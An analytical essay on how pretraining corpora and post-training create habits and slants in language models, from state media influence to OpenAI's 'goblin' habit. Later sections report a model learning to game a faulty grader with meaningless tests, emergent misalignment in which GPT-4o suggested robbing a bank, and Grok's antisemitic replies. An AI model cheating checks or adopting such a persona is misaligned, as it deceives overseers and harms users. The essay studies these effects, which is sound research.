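If control of the media shapes models' answers, the effect should also appear outside China. Study 6 covered 37 other countries. Each had to be home to at least 70% of the speakers of its official language, because text in a language spoken in many countries would come from several media systems. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in the local language and in English, using 4,941 prompts in all. They then compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

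The lower a country's press freedom, the more often the local-language answer was the more favourable one. For the countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers differed little between the languages, and the GPT models' answers were somewhat more critical in the local language.

The models in the *Nature* paper are old because the research spent almost a year and a half in review. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers report that they repeated the analysis with GPT-5.5 and 38 countries and found the same pattern, so it is not limited to retired models.

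### Could something else explain the pattern?

Another possible explanation is that Chinese text in general is more favourable to China's government, whoever wrote it. The experiment partly supports this, because even ordinary Chinese web pages made Llama 2's answers more favourable, but scripted articles had an additional effect. Nobody can separate the two effects in commercial models.

Censorship also removes criticism from ordinary websites, so a favourable slant in ordinary text may itself result from state control. That would fit the paper's broad claim that control of the media influences models. The paper does not have the evidence needed to support a narrower claim, that particular state articles caused a particular commercial model's answers.

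Post-training could also differ between languages. A developer might have collected fewer example answers about politics in Chinese than in English. In the Llama 2 experiment, every version received the same post-training, so post-training cannot explain why the three sets of documents had different effects. The comparisons of commercial models did not have this control. The 37-country result does not rule out post-training as an explanation, but it makes it less likely, because the differences in post-training would have to vary with press freedom across dozens of languages.

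A developer's choices can have a large effect. In a comparison with GPT-4o, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 gave answers more favourable to China for 99% of the prompts, in English as well as Chinese. The comparison cannot separate the effect of DeepSeek's training documents from that of later adjustments.

Translation might change the tone of an answer and so distort comparisons across languages. To allow for this, the language-model judges rated each pair in both languages, and the researchers averaged the results. The human ratings give further reassurance, because a general distortion should also have appeared in questions that were not about China.

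To test whether models might just be more positive in some languages, perhaps because they write them less well, Waight and colleagues also asked about the United States and China in the 37 countries' languages. The link with local press freedom did not appear for these questions, so general positivity is a poor explanation for it. Countries with little press freedom also differ from others in wealth, political attitudes and the amount of text online, and a comparison of 37 countries cannot fully separate these influences from that of press freedom.

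A different criticism, from the blog flyingpenguin, is that the paper's criteria for state propaganda apply equally to American narratives in English-language sources. This is a fair objection to treating the English answer as neutral or correct, but it weakens the main finding less, because that finding is about the difference between languages. Using Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the standard of comparison in the 37-country audit gave similar results, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese as the standard.

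Waight and colleagues accept that each of their six studies has other possible explanations, but argue that state control of the media best explains them all together. That is a reasonable judgement, but the audits of commercial models are still not causal tests. The researchers also have no evidence that governments set out to influence language models, which would be different from ordinary propaganda affecting them.

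### How much state media other languages contain

Chinese is a large language, so state outlets supply a small share of its web pages. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) released a dataset of 118 million state media articles in 114 languages. They found the articles by searching FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large corpora made from Common Crawl, for the web addresses of known outlets. Removing repeated copies of the same page leaves 58 million articles.

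"State media" is a broader category here than in the *Nature* paper because it includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. The table gives the share of each language's pages that came from state media, and the share of those state media pages that came from government-controlled outlets.

| Language | Pages from state media | Of these, from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
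| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

Controlled outlets therefore supplied at least 10% of all Uyghur pages and nearly 5% of all Belarusian ones. Most of the remaining state media pages in these two languages came from unlabelled outlets, which may or may not be independent. The "controlled" label does not show which government controls an outlet. From 2025, for example, the classification includes the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Radio Free Asia, among controlled outlets.

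Li and colleagues' figure of 0.2% for Chinese counts pages on the outlets' own sites, while the earlier figure of 1.64% in CulturaX includes copied wording wherever it appeared, so the two are not directly comparable. The shares for Uyghur and Belarusian could also miss state text on other sites.

State media never made up more than about 0.6% of the pages in the English corpus. The share of those pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the latest part of the rise to independent outlets blocking web crawlers, since the number of pages from controlled outlets changed far less.

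These shares don't show an effect on a model. Li and colleagues did test models' answers, but they supplied retrieved articles instead of training the models further, so their results concern chatbots that search the web. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, who owns disputed territories. Articles from one country's state media moved the answers toward that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English.

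### A slant is not a topical preference

Every question in the *Nature* audits named a country, leader or institution. The studies therefore measured what models wrote about a subject that someone else had raised, and not how often models raised it themselves. The two quantities combine in a simple way:

p(favourable text about a subject) = p(subject) × p(favourable | subject)

Suppose a model writes about Chinese politics in one of every 1,000 outputs from topic-neutral prompts, and 40% of those passages favour the government. If further training raises that share to 80%, favourable passages become twice as common, although the model brings up the subject no more often. Training could also make the model bring up the subject more often without changing the slant. It may have had both effects in the Llama 2 experiment, since the added articles were full of politics, but Waight and colleagues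 measured only the slant.

Models show a similar gap between the programming languages they recommend and the ones they use. Most of the models that Twist and colleagues tested recommended C++ for a trading platform but wrote the code in Python. Training documents that praise Rust could likewise lead a model to describe Rust more favourably without leading it to use Rust.

The study's design applies to these questions better than its result does. To test a forum's influence, researchers could continue pretraining one copy of a model on the forum's threads and another on different web pages about the same subjects, then give both copies topic-neutral prompts. To test a programming language's influence, they could train one copy on Rust solutions and another on Python solutions to the same problems, then count how often each copy uses each language when a request doesn't name one. Either test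 would need far more varied text than a single added source to resemble ordinary pretraining.

The comparison between languages is harder to reproduce for web communities and programming languages. Waight and colleagues expect a source to have most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats the same phrasing, and uses a language that is scarce in the training data and largely confined to one country. An English-language forum may be large, but its members write in many different ways, and most of the training data is also in English. An audit of a closed model therefore has no obvious way to isolate Reddit's influence that is equivalent to switching from English to Chinese. Programming languages are easier to separate by their syntax, but a prompt that contains Rust code already specifies the language, so it can't test which language the model would choose.

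## When does later training, and not the corpus, cause the preference?

Waight and colleagues kept post-training the same throughout their experiment on Chinese state media. Commercial developers change post-training between releases, which can create a habit even if the corpus stays the same. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit in unusual detail.

### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

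After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. The company looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked it to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. ChatGPT usually used the words in metaphors, and OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming.

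The habit grew more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Each personality has its own system prompt, standing instructions that come before the conversation. Nerdy's prompt described an enthusiastic, playful mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT.

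OpenAI took this as evidence against a general internet trend. If goblins had simply become more popular online, newer training documents would contain more of them, and mentions should have risen fairly evenly across ChatGPT. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a prompt that asks for nerdy, playful writing could lead a model to imitate fantasy fans in its training data and mention goblins only because they do. To rule that out, OpenAI needed evidence from the training process.

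During reinforcement learning, a model writes several outputs for the same task, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to outputs with these words. OpenAI does not report how much higher the scores were.

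The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins more often without it. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings during training, although the rates themselves could still have been far apart.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of spread in a controlled experiment. They trained small open models on answers that always included the word "Goblin", using one system prompt per model, and then tested each model under other prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, trained under "You are a helpful assistant", mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. The habit spread much less after training under a "playful mentor" prompt, with a gap of about 62 percentage points between answers with and without that prompt in one test. However, if a model had already learned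 the habit with no system prompt, later goblin training under special prompts spread almost completely, and the average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8.

Nerdy also describes a playful mentor, so these results might suggest that the habit spreads less than OpenAI saw. The comparison is loose, though, because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit through example answers instead of rewards.

GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less after OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered out training examples that contained them. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and even without Nerdy it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex to avoid goblins, gremlins and other creatures. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the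 instruction's exception for cases where they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". An instruction like this can hide a habit without changing the model's weights.

### How a reward becomes a document

Developers often reuse a model's outputs as example answers in later training, which OpenAI says can create a feedback loop. A reward for playful style also favours a word that happens to occur in playful outputs, so the model uses the word more. Some of those outputs become training examples, and a model trained on them uses the word even more readily. In GPT-5.5's example answers, OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but it found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

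A standard formula shows how quickly such a loop can build. Reward training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of that penalty and r(y) is the reward for output y, the ideal result is

new p(y) = old p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Suppose that 1% of outputs mention a goblin, that these earn 0.1 more reward than otherwise equal outputs, and that β is 0.05. The odds of a goblin then rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, which brings the share to 6.9%. If the developer trains the next model to imitate these outputs and applies the same reward again, the share reaches 35%, and a third round brings it to 80%. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own.)

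The corpus also matters in this formula, because a reward multiplies a probability that the model already has and so can only strengthen words that the model sometimes writes. Pretraining supplied the word "goblin" and its association with playful writing, and the reward made the model use the word habitually.

The two causes are even harder to separate in a model trained on an earlier model's output. A text search of GPT-5.5's training data would find many mentions of goblins, and influence functions might correctly identify those examples as strengthening the habit. Neither method would show that an earlier model wrote the examples after training on a faulty reward. If users post chatbot answers online, a later crawl can also bring them into a pretraining corpus. Researchers would need to know who or what wrote each document as well as what it contains.

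### Favoured words in assistants

Assistants are also known for using more ordinary words, such as "delve" and "intricate". A high count alone does not show overuse, because some words are common in certain kinds of writing. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) recommends comparing the count with that in other writing of the same genre.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, made such a comparison with 9,853 abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were in wide use. They gave the first half of each abstract to the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.2 3B and had each version continue it. The real second halves served as the human baseline.

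The assistant used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. The assistant's text used 814 words significantly more often than the base model's, and 813 of those were also more common than in the human text. Earlier research had listed 32 overused words, including forms of "delve", and 28 of them were more frequent in the assistant's output.

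The corpus alone therefore explains the preference for these words poorly, since the base model had learned from it too. But post-training has several parts, and the comparison doesn't show which one is responsible. Juzek and Ward suspect the stage in which people choose between pairs of answers. They tested this by showing participants, mostly from Africa, two versions of the same abstract, one with many of the favoured words and one with few. They chose this group because technology companies often hire raters in lower-income countries. They left out versions containing "delve" and other notorious words because readers had begun to react against them.

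Participants preferred the version with more favoured words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings. Juzek and Ward call this result highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, although each person could rate 20 pairs. Their second analysis accounts for this and implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The result is then only 1.5 standard errors from an even split, so chance could plausibly explain the difference. The very small p-value they report for this analysis comes from comparing the average with zero, not with 50%. In pairs where the version with more favoured words used "nuanced", which had the largest increase of all, participants chose that version only 46.6% of the time. The evidence that post-training changed the vocabulary is much stronger than the evidence that raters' tastes caused the change.

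### Similar answers from different models

Assistants from different companies can also give much the same answer to an open request. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each from more than 70 models. They converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning and compared the vectors, with 1 as the highest similarity. Responses from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our".

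Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the effect, because two answers to the same request share a topic and format even if their ideas differ. When they compared only answers with different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Without comparable answers from people, nobody can tell whether models converge more than human writers would.

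The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues describe two main kinds of answer, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues found a river in 80.5% and a weaver in 13.6%, and some answers used pickpockets, glaciers or candles. They interpret this as one dominant idea with many rare alternatives, which rewording the prompt may bring out.

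Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause but list pretraining data, post-training and contamination by machine-written text as possibilities. Kwon and Zou got more varied metaphors about time when they removed the chat template, which suggests that post-training is at least partly responsible.

### A preference passed on through numbers

A model can even acquire a preference from text that never mentions the subject, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers and separators, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining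 replies, without the instruction about the animal. In one test with Qwen2.5 7B, students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of their answers to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", up from 8.9% before training.

The effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. A simplified case shows why this matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ, and let J describe how the model's output on a number prompt responds to each weight. The gap between the two models' outputs is then about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step, of size η, to reduce the squared gap, then

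change in the student's weights = ηJᵀJΔ

overlap of this change with Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The overlap is never negative, so whatever the prompt is about, the student moves partly in the teacher's direction or, at worst, not toward it at all. If Δ also contains a preference for wolves, imitating the numbers can transfer some of it to the student. The result doesn't hold for a student with different starting weights, because its weights differ from the teacher's in a different way. The calculation covers only small changes to a teacher's weights, but the teachers in these experiments often got their preference from a prompt. It also does not guarantee that a visible preference will appear.

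*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested the condition by training Qwen students on numbers from an OLMo teacher, and OLMo students on numbers from a Qwen teacher. The preferences for cats, dogs and tigers did not transfer in either direction. When the OLMo teacher preferred tigers, the Qwen student chose tigers 2.6% of the time after training, compared with 8.4% before.

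Searching the documents for the responsible topic cannot work here, because a list of numbers has no topic. The same list might pass on a preference to one model but not another, so the cause is the match between the text and the student's starting weights. Filtering also works poorly. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, compared a teacher that had a preference with a neutral one and found the character that the first teacher overused most, such as an 8 as the second digit. When they banned it, another overused character often appeared. Even their widest ban left about a quarter of the transfer to a student.

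Subliminal learning is probably not a common source of preferences in commercial models. Nief and colleagues saw the effect with LoRA, which trains a small added set of weights and was also used in the Llama 2 experiment, but it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found it typically absent in full training, though explicit penalties on the training could induce it. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the usual method worked in only one of four models and failed for a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. Subliminal learning also requires a shared starting model, so it is unlikely to explain why unrelated companies' models answer alike. Those models could still learn the same phrases by openly imitating each other's text.

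### Grok's extremist replies

A habit can also appear without any training. On 8 July 2025, xAI's Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on the social network X. In an apology quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI blamed an update that was "independent of the underlying language model". The company said outdated code had made Grok susceptible to users' posts on X, including extremist ones, for 16 hours. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an old instruction in the system prompt had led Grok to mirror the tone and context of those posts.

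This explanation comes from xAI, which had an interest in defending its model. The short duration fits a fault in the instructions, but a company can also replace a model's weights and restore the old ones within 16 hours. A stronger test would give the same model the same posts, with and without the old instruction. Even if xAI is right about why the replies appeared that day, the update doesn't explain how Grok learned to write them.

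### Telling the causes apart

One useful test is to compare a base model with the assistant made from it. The prompts have to suit both models, such as half-finished abstracts, because a base model may not treat a question as a request. A habit that appears equally in both probably comes from the corpus, and one that appears only in the assistant probably comes from later training. The results are less clear for models like Olmo 3, whose developers add example instructions before post-training begins. Outsiders also cannot run the test on many commercial products, including the coding agents that favour certain tools.

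Removing the system prompt tests whether a habit depends on instructions, but the result can mislead. When Nief and colleagues removed the system prompt they had used in training, their student models' mentions of wolves fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. The preference was still in the weights, but it depended on a familiar prompt. It is better to test the model with and without the prompt, both before and after the suspect training. If the Nerdy prompt had produced just as many goblins before the reward training, the prompt alone would have explained them.

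Researchers can also measure a habit in the model versions a developer saves after each training stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures the variety of Olmo 3's answers this way on 15 tasks. The table shows how much each stage changed that variety, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Stage | Think (reasoning model) | Instruct (chat model) |
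|---|---|---|
| Example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Choices between pairs of answers | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38% | 34% |

The Think model lost most of its variety while learning from example answers, which came from only two other models. The Instruct model started from Think as it was after that first stage, and regained some variety from a broader set of examples. The base model kept 93% of its variety when the developers applied reinforcement learning to it directly. In this model family, the example answers evidently narrowed the output more than the rewards did. Some of the loss is harmless, because a model that stops making mistakes also gives less varied answers. On one set of Python problems, only 38% of the drop remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted just the correct answers.

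The most direct test is to train two copies of one saved model on the same tasks, one with the suspect reward and one without it. OpenAI does not report such a comparison for the goblins. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar comparison for cheating on programming tasks, using a grader that accepted a wrong solution if the model supplied a meaningless test. Qwen3 4B did not cheat before reinforcement learning. Afterwards, it cheated in 49.8% of responses under the training prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. Adding a penalty for changes to the model's default behaviour kept the rate at or below 0.2% under every prompt they tested. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the corpus cannot explain the difference.

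The same design would work for programming languages. Researchers could reward one copy of a model only for correct solutions in Python and another for correct solutions in any language, then compare which language each copy uses when the prompt doesn't specify one.

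## What happens when the sources are extremist, toxic or low in quality?

A model like Grok could have learned to write antisemitic replies from extremist forums, since posts from Stormfront and 4chan passed C4's filters. But a model can learn several things from such forums, some more harmful than others. It can learn facts about an extremist movement, such as its history and slogans, or learn to recognise hateful text, as a moderation tool must. It can also begin to write hateful text without being asked, or do so only after a slight change, such as training on a few thousand more examples.

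Each of these effects needs its own test, because the same documents can improve a model on one and make it worse on another.

### Adding 4chan posts to a clean corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measured how training on 4chan posts affects a model's ability to recognise toxic text and its tendency to write it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean text from C4 plus posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and trained each version twice from different random starting points. Adding posts increased the total from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall.

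The researchers had a reason to expect some benefit from the posts. A model represents far more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over every other feature j

Each v is a vector of length 1. The overlap is 0 when two vectors are at right angles and 1 when they lie along the same line. Three vectors spaced 60 degrees apart on a flat surface each have an entanglement of 0.5. If two of them are only 10 degrees apart and the third is roughly at right angles to both, the close pair each have an entanglement of 0.98 and the third has 0.09. Researchers could then weaken the third feature with little effect on the others, but weakening either of the close pair would also weaken the other.

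Li and colleagues first measured entanglement in a tiny network with four-dimensional vectors and 12 features. Features that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples of these features, their entanglement fell toward the other features' average of about 0.8. C4 contains little toxic text, so by analogy a model trained only on C4 might not separate toxicity clearly from other concepts.

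Nobody has a full list of Olmo-1B's features, so the researchers trained probes. Each probe was a simple classifier that used the activity of one of the model's 384 attention heads to predict whether people had labelled a text as toxic. The probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model whose training data was 25% 4chan text than in the model trained on none, and more of them reached high accuracy. This fits the result from the tiny network, but it doesn't directly show that toxicity was less entangled with other concepts.

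The models with more 4chan text were also better at classifying passages as toxic. Their general knowledge hardly changed. With the same number of training tokens, the score on the MMLU test was 31.2% without 4chan text and peaked at 32.8% with 20% 4chan text. Guessing would score 25%.

The researchers gave the models 3,000 prompts from each of two collections. ToxiGen contains harmless and hateful statements about demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences chosen to draw out toxic endings. Perspective API, an automatic tool, scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 100. More 4chan text in the training data made the unmodified models more toxic, up to a share of 20%.

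The order changed once the researchers steered the models by shifting the activity of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction as each model generated text. The table compares models trained without 4chan text with models whose training data contained 10% 4chan text. The last column shows loss on ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages the model.

| 4chan share and treatment | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
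|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, no steering | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10%, no steering | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 0%, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10%, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 0%, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10%, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10%, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Steered models were least toxic when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data. With more 4chan text their toxicity rose again, though it stayed below that of the steered clean model. The lowest scores required strong steering, which nearly doubled the perplexity of the 10% model. A fairer comparison is between treatments that did similar damage, such as strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 10% model. The 10% model was then much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but no better on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

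Post-training gave clearer evidence on that second collection. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model scored 29.7 and the 10% model scored 13.0, with almost the same loss. The gap was much smaller after training on example answers alone, with scores of 28.0 and 25.8.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to force harmful output. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded 46% of the time on the clean model and 38.5% on the 10% model. With so few prompts, chance could explain that gap.

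These models are very small and trained on less than 1% as much text as Olmo 3. The researchers advise developers to find the best share by experiment rather than copy the 10% figure. Toxicity is also different from ideology, since a calm essay in favour of racial segregation could get a low toxicity score. Unlike Waight and colleagues, who did so for state media, Li and colleagues did not measure the politics of the output, so their results do not show whether the posts made the models' answers more extremist.

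### Short, popular posts

Text can be low in quality without being hateful. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued the pretraining of four models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on posts from Twitter (now X). "Brain rot" is slang for the supposed effect of trivial online content on people. In the paper, it means lower test scores and less safe answers after a model has trained on such content.

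The study defined junk in two ways. The first used only length and popularity. Junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. A short, popular joke could therefore count as junk even if it was well written. The second definition was based on content. GPT-4o mini labelled a post as junk if it had a superficial subject, such as a conspiracy theory, or an attention-seeking style, such as clickbait. Its labels matched those of three graduate students 76% of the time.

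The junk and control sets were matched in size, at about 1.2 million tokens each under the first definition. Every model then received the same short instruction training. The table shows the scores for Llama 3 8B.

| Test | Before the posts | Long, ignored posts (control) | Short, popular posts (junk) | Better content (control) | Poor content (junk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, with written reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 | 76.6 | 67.7 |
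| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 | 93.8 | 86.2 |
| Risk of following harmful instructions (lower is better) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 84.4 |

Training on short, popular posts lowered the science score by 14.9 points compared with the control, and training on posts with poor content lowered it by 8.9. The risk score, in the last row, rose almost as much after training on the better posts as after training on the poor ones, so the content of the junk posts cannot explain that loss of safety. Further training on almost any text can weaken a model's refusals.

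The study's most striking claim, that junk gives models "dark traits", rests on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on the short, popular posts, but it also rose to 39.7 after training on the control posts. An even mixture of the two gave 29.4, whereas a steady effect of junk should have put the mixture above the control.

Junk posts selected by popularity alone lowered the science score by 16.6 points, compared with 10.0 for those selected by length alone. Length had the larger effect on the model's ability to find information in long texts, which is less surprising, since the junk posts were all short.

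Most of the wrong science answers had no written reasoning before them, so the models may have copied the brevity of the posts but still been able to reason. Xing and colleagues tested this by having the damaged Llama model criticise and revise its own answers, which did not restore its accuracy. Criticism from GPT-4o mini helped, but it also supplied reasoning that Llama lacked. Ten times as much instruction training left the science score 17.3 points below the original. Junk does not explain all of that gap, because the control posts had already lowered the model's score by about five points.

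The results for mixtures are more relevant to ordinary pretraining, in which social media posts are one source among many. When short, popular posts made up 20% of the added text, the science score was 71.2, close to the control's 72.1. Under the second definition of junk, even 80% junk did not lower that score. The large losses came from unmixed junk added at the very end of training.

The comparison across models covers only four models. Xing and colleagues also found the effect at lower learning rates, without the instruction training and in larger models. These checks make it less likely that the effect is a technical accident, but they come from the same team and the same platform.

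### Bad examples and a "toxic persona"

A model can also produce harmful text on subjects its latest training didn't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice, and correct advice in the same fields did not cause misalignment.

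To find out what had changed inside the model, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on activity that GPT-4o produced while reading a sample of its pretraining data. They compared the activity of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features before and after the bad training, took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most, and steered the model with each. They called the feature with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it made the misaligned models much safer. The change in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others they examined.

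They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that bad advice makes one of these characters more likely. The reasoning resembles the earlier calculation for Reddit:

p(character | examples) ∝ p(character) × p(examples | character)

Suppose a malicious character starts with a probability of 0.1% and a helpful one with 99.9%. The malicious character gives bad advice half the time, and the helpful one 1% of the time. One piece of bad advice raises the probability of the malicious character to 4.8%, and a second raises it to 71%. These numbers are invented, and training does not literally perform this calculation. The malicious character also has other habits, such as recommending crime, so these become more likely even though no example contained them.

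If this account is right, a small amount of good training should reverse the change, since the helpful character is still there. Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code did reverse it, bringing the misalignment score down to almost zero.

### Which documents activate the persona?

Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Other features that could steer the model toward misalignment responded to sarcastic advice, fan fiction and scathing reviews. Such text does not have to come from extremist forums, because villains' words appear in novels, films and history books, and satire is common on ordinary websites.

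The passages also came from WebText, GPT-2's training corpus, not the data the team trained the autoencoder on. They show what the feature responds to, but not where GPT-4o learned it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked further into the possible sources. The researchers made four open models misaligned, found 23 features that could cause the behaviour, and ranked a million web pages from Olmo 3's training data by how strongly each page activated each feature. The top-ranked pages included descriptions of villains on fan sites, stories about domination, and blogs and opinion pieces on politically charged subjects. The researchers used Olmo 3's data as a substitute because the four models' own training data is secret.

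The researchers then tested whether such text could produce the behaviour. They selected pages linked to a feature, paired each with a suitable prompt, and trained the models to give the page as the answer. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, and in that case another 32% were incoherent. After training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote on the same themes, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time and incoherent ones 9.6% of the time. When the new questions and answers were based on random pages, 4.0% of its answers were misaligned.

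The villainous content therefore had an effect only when it took the form of an assistant's reply, or perhaps only when a language model had written it. Vetter and colleagues could not separate these two explanations. They suggest that the later examples may attach an existing character to the assistant's role instead of creating a new one, which would make pretraining necessary for the behaviour but not sufficient.

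They trained finished chat models on a small number of pages, so their experiment still does not test pretraining. A direct test would add or remove the pages during pretraining, which they could not afford. If these pages are part of the cause, blocking extremist sites would not be enough to solve the problem, because a developer would also have to remove villains from the fiction in the training data.

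### The case for removing harmful text

The evidence for filtering is strongest for keeping a model from learning specialised facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some with and some without documents on biology that could help someone cause harm. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then reviewed some of them so that harmless biology could stay. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training.

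The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject and about as well as the unfiltered model on everything else. They also withstood attempts to restore the knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after pretraining, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

This is good causal evidence about training sources, though it concerns what the models know, not which subjects they raise. The filtered models still used the answer when the researchers put a passage containing it in the prompt, so a chatbot with web search could recover some of what the filter had removed.

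O'Brien and colleagues doubt that the same method would work for toxicity. Specialised facts are precise and appear in few documents, so a model that was not trained on those documents cannot easily supply the facts. Writing an insult or agreeing to a harmful request takes no rare knowledge. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, but it fits the results of experiments that filtered out toxic text.

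### The case for keeping and labelling it

According to Li and colleagues, Longpre and colleagues found in 2023 that filtering toxic text out of training data made models worse at identifying toxic text and at answering questions in most subject areas. A developer who wants a model to moderate a forum therefore has a reason to keep some toxic text in the training data.

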